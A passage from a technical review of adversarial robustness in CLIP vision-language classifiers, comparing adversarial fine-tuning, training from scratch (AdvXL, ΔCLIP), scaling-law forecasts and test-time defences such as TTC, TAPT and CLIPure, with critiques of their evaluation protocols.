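| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | TGA-ZSR | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 83.4 | 31.1 | 88.7 | 24.5 |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | QT-AFT with labels | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 58.0 | 26.9 | 75.0 | 32.4 |
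| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | QT-AFT with captions | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 51.9 | 19.6 | 70.9 | 33.2 |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | TeCoA | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 31.85 | 16.21 | 66.78 | 29.81 |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | PMG-AFT | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 23.72 | 19.17 | 71.20 | 48.66 |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | TGA-ZSR | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 46.50 | 19.20 | 85.90 | 40.28 |
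| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | SAFT-L | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 46.61 | 20.22 | 85.81 | 42.88 |

PMG-AFT has the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in both halves of the table, ahead of the newer methods. Its advantage over TeCoA in clean accuracy is less consistent across papers. PMG-AFT's developers, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, found that it beat TeCoA by 8.72 points on average. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision* the two are nearly equal on the zero-shot datasets (43.1% and 43.3%), and in the tests by Zhang, Huang and colleagues PMG-AFT is almost 6 points behind. Unsuitable default settings may explain the result in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, but not the one from Zhang, Huang and colleagues, who used the same dataset as PMG-AFT's developers.

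TGA-ZSR is close to the best at 1/255. At 4/255 it has by far the highest clean accuracy but the lowest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and across 16 zero-shot datasets it averages 10.3% under attack, while every other method in that comparison exceeds 21%. It scores 83.4% on clean ImageNet images, close to what an ordinary classifier with this architecture achieves. The model seems to have learned ImageNet's labels well but gained little robustness that carries over to other data.

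Comparing labels with captions isolates the effect of the text, because the rest of the QT-AFT loss stays the same. Replacing labels with captions lowers robust accuracy on ImageNet, which supplies the training classes, from 26.9% to 19.6%, but raises the average on the 16 other datasets from 23.3% to 25.8%. On CIFAR-10 the difference is 0.8 points, which is too small to matter with 1,000 images.

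*Quality Text, Robust Vision* also edited the captions to see which words matter. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered average robust accuracy by 1.5 points, and removing nouns lowered it by 2.6. One apparent exception is a texture dataset whose class names are mostly adjectives, where removing nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%. The scores for that dataset in this comparison all match whole numbers of images out of 96, so the rise would be six images.

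With the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT no longer leads on average. It scores 24.7% under attack over 12 zero-shot datasets, against 25.5% for FARE and 25.0% for TeCoA. PCAM again distorts the comparison, this time against QT-AFT. FARE scores 48.0% on PCAM with and without an attack. QT-AFT has learned something about the clean images, where it scores 60.7%, but it drops to 28.4% under attack. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads FARE by an average of 0.8 points under attack.

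### Attacks aimed at a single caption

SAFT grew out of the observation that the training attack often lowers an image's similarity to a short caption but not to a more detailed description. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used PGD to lower the similarity between ImageNet images of six animal classes and the caption "a photo of a" followed by the class name. This similarity fell for every image. They then compared the same attacked images with more detailed descriptions from a language model, and the similarity had fallen for only 64.8% of them. With a third measure, which matches crops of the image with such descriptions, it had fallen for 28.6%.

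An attack aimed at one caption can thus leave intact much of what CLIP recognises in the image. The encoder then trains only on perturbations that exploit the wording of one template, not on those that would weaken the image's match with several descriptions at once. This fits Fort's finding that attacks on one class name transferred poorly to long descriptions.

The 28.6% figure overstates the effect of wording. The attack altered the whole image without accounting for the crops, so part of its failure comes from the image rather than the text. Lower similarity also doesn't always produce a wrong label, because the classifier errs only when another class scores higher.

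*Quality Text, Robust Vision* gives cleaner evidence, with cosine similarities for 10,000 ImageNet images. A TeCoA attack lowers the images' average similarity to their labels from 0.285 to 0.120 (58%), but their similarity to detailed captions only from 0.313 to 0.203 (35%). FARE's attack, which uses no text, lowers the label similarity to 0.170 and the caption similarity to 0.157. QT-AFT's attack lowers the caption similarity to 0.091.

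Evaluators should attack the classifier that is in use. If it compares images with one template, the attack should use that template. If it averages several descriptions per class, the attack has to use the averaged vectors, or the score will be too high.

SAFT's gains depend a lot on the attack. Over the 15 zero-shot datasets, SAFT-L beats TGA-ZSR by 3.85 points under 100-step PGD and by 7.51 under a Carlini-Wagner attack, but by only 1.17 under AutoAttack. SAFT-L's PGD average had a standard deviation of 1.04 points across three training runs, so its lead under AutoAttack could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, SAFT-L scores 52.26% under PGD, 57.73% under Carlini-Wagner and 42.88% under AutoAttack, so the first two attacks overestimate its robustness. SAFT-L also scores higher than PMG-AFT under those two attacks, but lower under AutoAttack, where PMG-AFT scores 48.66%.

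It is also unclear whether the varied wording produces the gain. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested SAFT-L and TGA-ZSR with 13 templates on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. SAFT-L led by 6.41 points on the template both models had trained with, and by at most 6.96 on unfamiliar ones such as "a tattoo of the" followed by the class name. If SAFT mainly made the encoder insensitive to wording, its lead should grow more than that when the wording changes. The descriptions may instead make the training attack harder to resist, which would help with any template.

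Zhang, Huang and colleagues list baseline scores for PMG-AFT on ImageNet of 15.02% under PGD, 12.92% under Carlini-Wagner and 19.17% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack should give the lowest score or come close to it, so the three tests probably used different images or settings. If they used the same images and settings, 19.17% overstates PMG-AFT's robust accuracy.

SAFT's largest scores are for ViT-L/14 trained on TinyImageNet and tested with PGD at 1/255. In that test, SAFT-L keeps 50.70% accuracy on ImageNet and 66.60% on CIFAR-10, while FARE keeps 35.09% and 45.82%. The same table lists identical robust and clean accuracy for SAFT-L, to two decimal places, on three other datasets, including 95.64% on STL-10. It is implausible that the attack failed on every image in three datasets but succeeded on the rest, and a copying error is the simplest explanation. Until someone runs AutoAttack on these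 weights, the ViT-L/14 scores for SAFT are weaker evidence than those for TeCoA and FARE.

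## Models trained on attacked images from the start

Fine-tuning starts from a finished CLIP encoder, but an image encoder can also be trained on attacked images from the first batch. With a ten-step attack, training takes about 11 times as much compute. Researchers have enough compute to do this for two passes over ImageNet, but not for billions of images from the web.

### Small images and weak attacks first

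Wang, Li and colleagues reduce the computation needed for adversarial training with a two-stage method called AdvXL (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024). In the long first stage, the network trains on shrunken images with one or two PGD steps per image. In the short second stage, it trains on 224 × 224 pixel images with three PGD steps per image.

Most of the saving in compute comes from using smaller images. A vision transformer's compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches. With patches 14 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 image has 256 patches and an 84 × 84 image has 36, about a seventh as many. Using one attack step instead of three also halves the number of passes, from four to two.

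Wang, Li and colleagues tested these shortcuts one at a time on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, using PGD with 20 steps at 4/255:

- **Image size.** Pre-training at full size gave 54.5% robust accuracy. Shrinking the images to 112 × 112 cut the pre-training computation to a quarter and gave 52.5%. Hiding three quarters of the patches at random saves as much, but gave only 46.5%.
- **Attack strength.** Pre-training with one PGD step gave 52.5%, the same as with three steps.
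- **The second stage.** Without it, the model pre-trained on small images reached only 39.3%.

The weak attack is therefore good enough for most of the training, as long as a stronger one follows.

Web images come with captions instead of labels, so AdvXL trains on them using CLIP's original loss with a frozen text encoder, and the attack perturbs the images so that they no longer match their captions. The largest model, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion parameters, was trained on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs. It processed 5.12 billion samples at 84 × 84 pixels, 38.4 million at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336, where an image counts as a new sample each time it is shown.

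AdvXL scored 71.0% on 5,000 ImageNet validation images under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 59.6% under the same attack. AdvXL used about 12 times as much computation as that model, and Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that the same training without their shortcuts would have taken about 250 times as much.

The model was also robust to attacks not included in its training. It kept 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

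### ΔCLIP: robust zero-shot classification

AdvXL's training included ImageNet, so its ImageNet score is not zero-shot. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to build ΔCLIP and tested it as a zero-shot classifier. ΔCLIP's image encoder is a ViT-H/14, larger than the ViT-L/14 used in most of the fine-tuning papers. The training data is again DataComp-1B, with equal parts original web captions and machine-written ones.

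"From scratch" applies only to the image encoder. Wang, Xie and colleagues first trained the text encoder on clean data and then froze it. They also added a loss that trains the model to generate the caption, because this improved both clean and robust accuracy in early experiments. The adversarial training had three stages.

| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Training budget | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
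| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The whole run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Running every sample with the third stage's settings would have taken roughly nine times as much compute, counting patches and passes.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested robustness with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, running each for 100 steps at 4/255 on 1,000 random images per dataset. Under attack, ΔCLIP scored 60.0% on ImageNet and 68.0% on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracies were 74.8% and 95.1%, close to the 76.6% and 94.9% of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at the same image size. OpenAI's model scored zero under attack on both datasets.

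The ΔCLIP paper reports an improvement of about 20 points on ImageNet over the best earlier robust CLIP models. Its table shows leads of 17.5 points over TeCoA and 24.6 over FARE, both fine-tuned at 4/255. The lead is larger on datasets that resemble ImageNet less. On CIFAR-10 it is 38.3 points over TeCoA, and on Stanford Cars ΔCLIP scores 88.0% under attack, while FARE, the next best, scores 12.7%.

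Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overfits the encoder to ImageNet, and that ΔCLIP avoids this because its training data is more varied. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't isolate the cause, because ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder, larger input images, more image-text pairs, better captions, an extra loss and a larger budget in its last stage than the fine-tuned models. A fairer test would be to fine-tune an ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B, using attacked ImageNet images.

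More data did not help on every dataset. On EuroSAT's satellite images, ΔCLIP has a clean accuracy of 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for OpenAI's encoder at the same image size. Under attack, ΔCLIP scores 5.0%, lower than both TeCoA and FARE.

On CIFAR-10, TeCoA and FARE score 29.7% and 27.2% in these tests, each 7.4 points less than in *Robust CLIP* at the same budget. Wang, Xie and colleagues warn that they drew a different random sample, but scores on two samples of 1,000 images should rarely differ by more than about four points. Their attack may have changed the enlarged image instead of the original 32 × 32 one. If so, ΔCLIP's 68.0% would also be higher under the *Robust CLIP* protocol.

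### Beside the best purpose-built classifiers

A purpose-built classifier has a fixed list of classes and trains on images from the same dataset used to test it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top score in RobustBench's model list rose from 59.53% for a 2019 model to 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024.

The 73.71% score comes from a convolutional network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was still the top CIFAR-10 score in the list that Croce and colleagues last updated in March 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The list's top ImageNet model then was MIMIR Swin-L, a transformer, with 59.68% at 4/255. The list covers only models that anyone can download through the RobustBench software. It omits AdvXL, so 59.68% was not the best published ImageNet score even in 2025,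 and neither score should be taken as the 2026 record.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher CIFAR-10 score, 74.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The score is self-reported, and RobustBench does not list the model.

The maintainers' checks matter because AutoAttack alone can rank the wrong model first. In an older copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website, a model from 2021 had the highest score under AutoAttack, 71.28%. Attack images made against the network it was built on and then transferred to it lowered this to 64.20%. Wu and colleagues' model is an ordinary vision transformer, so there is less reason to expect a similar drop.

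| Source | Model | Trained on the test dataset's own training images | Attack | Budget | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | yes, plus web images | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 83.9 | 71.0 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | yes, plus web images | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 83.9 | 69.8 |
| Croce and colleagues | MIMIR Swin-L | yes | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 |
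| Wang, Xie and colleagues | ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | no | two APGD attacks | 4/255 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | yes, plus generated images | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | yes, plus generated images | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | no | two APGD attacks | 4/255 | 95.1 | 68.0 |

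On ImageNet, ΔCLIP is level with the best model in the 2025 list, although it never trained on ImageNet's labels and can classify images with any list of descriptions. That is a remarkable result for a zero-shot classifier. (*CLIPure* reports higher scores than any of these for a test-time defence.)

AdvXL's ViT-H/14 is a closer comparison because it has the same architecture as ΔCLIP and also processed 5.12 billion small DataComp-1B samples. Its accuracy under attack is almost 10 points higher than ΔCLIP's, and its clean accuracy is 9 points higher. ΔCLIP keeps 80% of its clean accuracy under attack and AdvXL keeps 83%, so most of the robustness gap comes from AdvXL being better at classifying ImageNet images in general rather than at resisting attacks.

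The CIFAR-10 scores are for different budgets, but a larger budget can only lower robust accuracy, so ΔCLIP would score at most about 68% at 8/255, and probably a good deal less. The purpose-built classifiers keep over 73% at that budget, so they are clearly more robust on CIFAR-10, unless ΔCLIP's attacker had the advantage of changing enlarged images. Wang, Xie and colleagues give no score at 8/255, although they used that budget in the last stage of training.

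### The separate effects of data, size and training time

The models in this comparison differ in several ways at once. Two of the papers also changed one factor at a time.

| Source | Changed factor | Unchanged | Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues | model: ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 | ImageNet, number of samples | PGD-20, 4/255 | 52.5 to 54.7 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | data: 1.28 million to about 13 million images | ViT-L/16, number of samples | PGD-20, 4/255 | 54.7 to 56.1 |
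| Wang, Li and colleagues | first stage: 256 million to 789 million samples | ViT-L/16, larger dataset | PGD-20, 4/255 | 56.1 to 58.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | model: ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 | data, 2,000 epochs | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 71.31 to 72.17 |
| Wu and colleagues | training time: 2,000 to 6,000 epochs | data, ViT-B/2 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 71.31 to 72.52 |
| Wu and colleagues | data: real CIFAR-10 images only to 90% generated images | ViT-B/2, 1,000 epochs | PGD-40, 8/255 | 56.85 to 73.77 |

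Most single changes raise accuracy on attacked images by one or two points, but adding generated training images raised it by 17. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network that trains on attacked versions of them for a thousand epochs overfits badly. Wu and colleagues therefore added images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Clean accuracy also rose by 17 points, from 77.16% to 94.40%.

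The factors also depend on one another. On ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L/16 to the larger ViT-H/14 added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy, but with the larger dataset and longer training it added 2.2. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that large models need large datasets to reach their potential. (ViT-H/14 also trained with an extra attack step, so its rows are not a pure test of size.)

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that a small change in architecture, replacing the layer that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutional layers, significantly affected robustness.

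None of these experiments compares adversarial training from scratch with adversarial fine-tuning of the same encoder on the same data, so it is unknown how much of ΔCLIP's lead comes from the training method.

### How far more computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger models and datasets could raise robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a convolutional network, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets had 5 to 100 million generated images, from generators of varying quality. To the results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training images D. For perfect generated images it is

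$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data. Worse generators raise both B and E.

The fit showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher. The 73.71% model is a larger version trained on 500 million samples, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

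In the long-range forecast by Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy at 8/255 levels off near 90%, which is also about where they put human performance. Reaching the human level would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times the computation used for the 73.71% model, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

The exact ceiling is uncertain because it depends on which formula is fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three kinds of curve, one of which was a plain power law without the term E. For one of the better generators, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while the other two curves put the lowest possible loss at 0.55 and 0.56, however much computation is used. All three fit the data from models of today's size reasonably well, so those data can't show whether there is a ceiling. All three also predict that progress through scale alone will be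 slow.

The forecast also assumes current methods. The scaling law covers only WideResNets, and Wu and colleagues exceeded 73.71% with a transformer. On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy did not level off up to their largest runs. From their smallest model to a ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B, computation grew 77-fold and robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 52.5% to 68.2%, or about 2.5 points per doubling.

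### How people do on the same images

Some attacked images may no longer show their original class, which would explain an accuracy ceiling below 100%. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions, then the clean ones, and rated their confidence in each label as high or low. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

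The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. Assuming they would all have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

Some attacked images, including one of a horse, no longer look like their true class to people. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. The usual budget of 8/255 is therefore not always small enough to preserve the true label, at least when the attack targets a robust network.

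The 90.46% measures people's accuracy under a transfer attack, since the attack used the network's gradients, so it should not be read as human robust accuracy. It is also an upper estimate, because nobody labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right. People were about 25 points more accurate on the clean versions than on the attacked ones, but they still mislabelled roughly one clean image in nine. About 3 of the 9.5 points of human error would therefore have occurred without the attack.

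Without the 727 invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. The network's new score is somewhat generous because the search for invalid images covered only its mistakes. The same rule would also remove any correct answers on images that no longer show their class. Even so, the network remains about 17 points behind the human estimate.

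## Defences applied at test time, as their authors report them

A test-time defence leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and works on each image, its vector or the prompt just before CLIP chooses a label. Developers of these defences hope to keep nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on clean images and avoid adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation and usually lowers that accuracy. Some also add their defence to a model that someone else has already fine-tuned.

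The meaning of a score depends on which system the attacker targets. In the test that is easier for the defence, the attacker runs PGD or AutoAttack on plain CLIP, and the defence then processes the resulting images. This is a transfer attack, so the score applies only to attackers who ignore the defence. In the harder test, the attack runs through the defence, so each gradient step accounts for how the defence will change the image. Both tests give upper bounds on robust accuracy, but the bound from the easier test can be extremely loose.

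### TTC: attacking the attacked image

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* introduced test-time counterattack (TTC), which starts from an observation about noise. Add a little random noise *n* to an image and measure how far its vector moves, relative to the vector's length:

$$\tau(x)=\frac{\lVert f(x+n)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}.$$

Small random noise changes the encoder's output less for images altered by PGD than for clean images. The paper calls the altered images "falsely stable" and explains this by saying that PGD follows the directions in which the encoder is most sensitive until the image reaches a point where the encoder is no longer sensitive in those directions. Random noise spreads over all directions, so hardly any of it falls along the few in which the encoder is still sensitive. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since an attack with a limited budget need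 not reach such a point. Earlier work on a related defence found the opposite, that adversarial images are more sensitive to small noise than clean ones.

TTC uses this difference to decide when to act:

1. It adds random noise of up to 4/255 per value and computes τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, it treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy version.
3. If τ is lower, it takes a few PGD steps that move the image's vector as far as possible from where it was, again within 4/255.
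4. It averages the perturbations from all steps, giving the later ones more weight, and classifies the result. With two steps, the last perturbation gets 87% of the weight.

The defence moves away from the attacked vector without using the right label, on the assumption that this will usually lead back towards the right class.

Under PGD-10 at 1/255, TTC raises CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17%. Accuracy rises from 0.74% to 28.75% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.15% to 38.41% on ImageNet. At 4/255, average accuracy with TTC is 20.63%, with 28.51% on CIFAR-10 and 12.68% on ImageNet. The encoder is probably a small one, likely ViT-B/32, since the undefended model's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 59.69%.

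In the 1/255 setting, average clean accuracy falls by only 1.76 points, but accuracy on ImageNet falls by 10.30 points. Accuracy on EuroSAT rises by 10.65 points. The random noise accounts for all of this gain, since noise without any counterattack gives exactly the same accuracy. Without EuroSAT, the average loss is about 2.6 points.

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 81.18% both with TTC and with noise alone, so the threshold stopped practically every counterattack on a clean image. On ImageNet, noise alone lowers clean accuracy by only 0.35 points, so counterattacks on clean images cause almost all of the loss with TTC. The threshold also stopped many counterattacks that were needed on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Setting it to 0.4 raises accuracy on those images from 28.75% to 52.36%, but lowers average clean accuracy over the 16 datasets from 59.75% to 47.75%.

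TTC also has to be tuned to the approximate strength of the attack. The tests use two counterattack steps against attacks at 1/255 and five at 4/255. With five steps, clean accuracy on ImageNet drops to 34.00%. The paper acknowledges that the number of steps is hard to choose when the attack strength is unknown, and recommends no more than three. Its scores at 4/255 therefore depend on information that a real defender would lack.

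Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), a much simpler defence, does surprisingly well in the same tests. It classifies nine flipped and cropped versions of each image and combines the answers. It averages 33.28% at 1/255, against 39.17% for TTC, but beats TTC on CIFAR-10 with 41.35%. Its results vary more between runs (the standard deviation of its average is about 4 points), but it does not reduce clean accuracy.

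TTC can also run on top of fine-tuned encoders. For models trained on TinyImageNet, it raises average accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255 from 26.54% to 29.06% for TeCoA, from 28.76% to 30.81% for PMG-AFT, and from 20.00% to 33.85% for FARE. Clean accuracy falls by at most 1.1 points. The gains are smaller for TeCoA and PMG-AFT because adversarial fine-tuning makes an encoder less responsive to small pixel changes, including those TTC makes, and FARE reduces that sensitivity less.

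In all these tests, the attacker knows the weights and gradients of the deployed CLIP model but not the defence, which makes the tests easier for the defence than if the attacker knew both. The appendix describes an attack that takes TTC into account by approximating the counterattack with a single step and including that step in the loss that PGD maximises, but it gives no score for it.

### Contrastive spectral rectification: a blurred copy as a guide

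TTC moves the image away from a suspect point but has no target to move it towards. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* supplies a target by blurring the image with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the vectors of clean images and of images with random noise changed gradually as the blur increased, while those of attacked images changed abruptly, even at an attack budget of only 1/255.

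The defence first computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the blurred copy's vector. If the similarity is above a threshold, it leaves the image untouched, unlike TTC, which always adds noise. Otherwise, it looks for a small correction δ that increases

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_{\text{low}})\big)-\lambda\,\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big),$$

where *x*<sub>low</sub> is the blurred copy and λ sets the weight of the second term. The correction pulls the vector towards that of the blurred image and pushes it away from that of the suspect one. After a few gradient steps, the defence keeps the version with the highest value. Classifying the blurred copy directly would be simpler, but blurring also removes details that CLIP needs to tell similar classes apart.

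Some evidence suggests that attackers cannot easily avoid fine detail. An attack restricted to low frequencies (broad, gradual changes) needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack did at 2/255, and it left visible wavy patterns. However, an attacker who knows the defence could use some fine detail and still succeed, either by keeping the similarity just above the threshold or by changing the label of the blurred copy too.

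The paper reports that its defence beats the best earlier one by an average of 6.9 points under PGD and 18.1 points under APGD across 16 datasets. The attack, as the paper defines it, maximises the loss of plain CLIP, without the filter or the correction. The scores therefore measure how well the defence repairs images made to attack CLIP without the defence.

### TAPT: a new prompt for every image

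Both defences so far change the image. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces test-time adversarial prompt tuning, which changes the prompt instead. The prompt consists of learned vectors, rather than words, that go into the network alongside the ordinary input. Textual prompts go into the text encoder and visual prompts into the image encoder. The method has three versions: visual prompts alone, visual and textual prompts that share parameters, and separate prompts for the two encoders.

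For each test image, TAPT makes 63 randomly cropped and flipped versions and keeps the most confident tenth of the resulting 64 images. It then takes one gradient step on the prompt to lower the loss

$$L=H(\bar p)+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}}.$$

H is the entropy of the average prediction over the selected versions, and it is low when those versions are confidently assigned to the same class. The other two terms compare the mean and variance of the image's features, layer by layer, with values computed beforehand on ImageNet. L<sub>adv</sub> uses values from a prompt trained on attacked images, and L<sub>clean</sub> uses values from a prompt trained on clean ones. These two terms have equal weight in the tests (α = 0.5).

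TAPT resets the prompt after classifying each image. Resetting it only after every 32 images raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 49.92% to 51.62%, but lowered the average over ten other datasets from 47.85% to 44.50%. Without any resets, accuracy fell to 0.48% on ImageNet and 3.79% on the others. Wang, Chen and colleagues recommend resetting after every image, partly because an attacker could otherwise use a series of images to corrupt the prompt.

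TAPT doesn't retrain CLIP's own weights, but its starting prompt comes from 100 rounds of adversarial training on a small ImageNet sample with 16 images per class. It doesn't need labelled images from the datasets it is later used on.

With ViT-B/16 and AutoAttack at 1/255, the version of TAPT with separate prompts averages about 54% accuracy over ImageNet and ten other datasets. The adversarially trained prompt without test-time tuning averages 17.2%, and plain CLIP 0.1%. TAPT also has higher clean accuracy than the prompt without test-time tuning, for example 65.8% against 63.8% on ImageNet. The datasets don't include CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

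Wang, Chen and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, but the attacker perturbs the image "prior to inference", before TAPT begins to tune the prompt. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, replacing PGD with the stronger AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of one fixed prompt from 61.7% to 53.2%, but slightly raises accuracy with TAPT, from 81.0% to 81.5%. These scores also suggest that the attack didn't run through the tuning, because a stronger attack on the whole system should not do worse than a weaker one, though it easily could if it targeted a different model.

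*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* groups R-TPT with TAPT as defences that tune the prompt by lowering the entropy of the predictions.

### CLIPure: cleaning the image vector

Purification defences try to turn an attacked input back into a likely clean one. Most use an image generator to clean the pixels. *CLIPure* instead cleans the vector that CLIP's image encoder produces. It estimates how likely a vector is for a clean image, then takes ten gradient steps that raise this likelihood, rescaling the vector to length 1 at each step. Without the rescaling, its developers couldn't get the defence above 10% on ImageNet. The two versions differ in how they estimate the likelihood:

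- **CLIPure-Cos** uses the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the text vector of a template without a class name, "a photo of a."
- **CLIPure-Diff** uses a part of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, that learned to produce CLIP image vectors. It adds noise to the vector and has the generator predict that noise. A small prediction error counts as high likelihood.

The case for cleaning vectors instead of pixels rests on a formula for "purification risk", which measures the mismatch between the attack and the attempt to reverse it. The paper derives a lower bound for it:

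$$\text{risk}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla\log p(x_{\text{adv}})\rVert^2\,\sigma^2\Delta t\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{adv}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

The first term is small where the likelihood changes smoothly. σ and Δt describe the noise and the duration of the attack. The second term lowers the bound when attacked and clean inputs are easy to tell apart. In a test on 512 ImageNet images, the KL divergence was several orders of magnitude larger for CLIP's vectors than for pixels.

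That argument has two weaknesses. First, a low lower bound doesn't guarantee that the risk is low. Second, the 512 attacked images were made against plain CLIP, so they show how far an ordinary attack moves the vector, which may be further than an attack has to move it. An attacker who knows about the purification can look for a wrong vector that counts as likely.

The main scores come from the same two APGD attacks that reduced undefended CLIP to 0.0%. The tests used 1,000 images per dataset, with a ViT-L/14 encoder for ImageNet. CLIPure-Cos scored 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, while CLIPure-Diff scored 88.0% and 65.0%. Clean accuracy with CLIPure-Cos was 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on ImageNet, slightly above plain CLIP's. With CLIPA's larger ViT-H/14 encoder, the ImageNet score rose to 79.3%.

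The abstract compares the two main scores with previous bests of 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and 59.6% on ImageNet, but earlier defences had scored higher on both. On CIFAR-10, the paper's table lists an earlier defence, RDC, at 75.7%. On ImageNet, the comparison omits AdvXL, which had reached 71.0% under the full AutoAttack in 2024. Including AdvXL reduces the claimed ImageNet improvement from 13 points to 1.6, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images.

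Some of the scores look suspicious even without a new attack, because they level off as the allowed perturbation grows, which suggests that the attack is failing. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, an attack at 4/255 lowers CLIPure-Cos's score only from 99.6% to 99.4%. On CIFAR-10, CLIPure-Cos scores 91.1% at both 4/255 and 8/255. On Stanford Cars, CLIPure-Diff scores slightly higher at 4/255 (66.3%) than at 2/255 (65.9%).

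### CLIPure's correction

*CLIPure* now includes a correction from its developers, who found that their attack used incomplete gradients. Each purification step uses a gradient to update the vector, so an attacker needs the derivative of that gradient to work out how a pixel affects the final vector. The software computes this second derivative only if a setting called create_graph is on, and in their tests it was off. The attack's gradients therefore left out how purification responds to the image. The corrected paper calls this gradient obfuscation, another name for gradient masking, and no longer presents the headline tests as genuine attacks on the defence.

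In a new test, the developers ran the gradient-free Square Attack at 8/255 on 512 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, CLIPure-Cos fell from 91.1% to 3.32%, about the same as plain CLIP at 4.10%.

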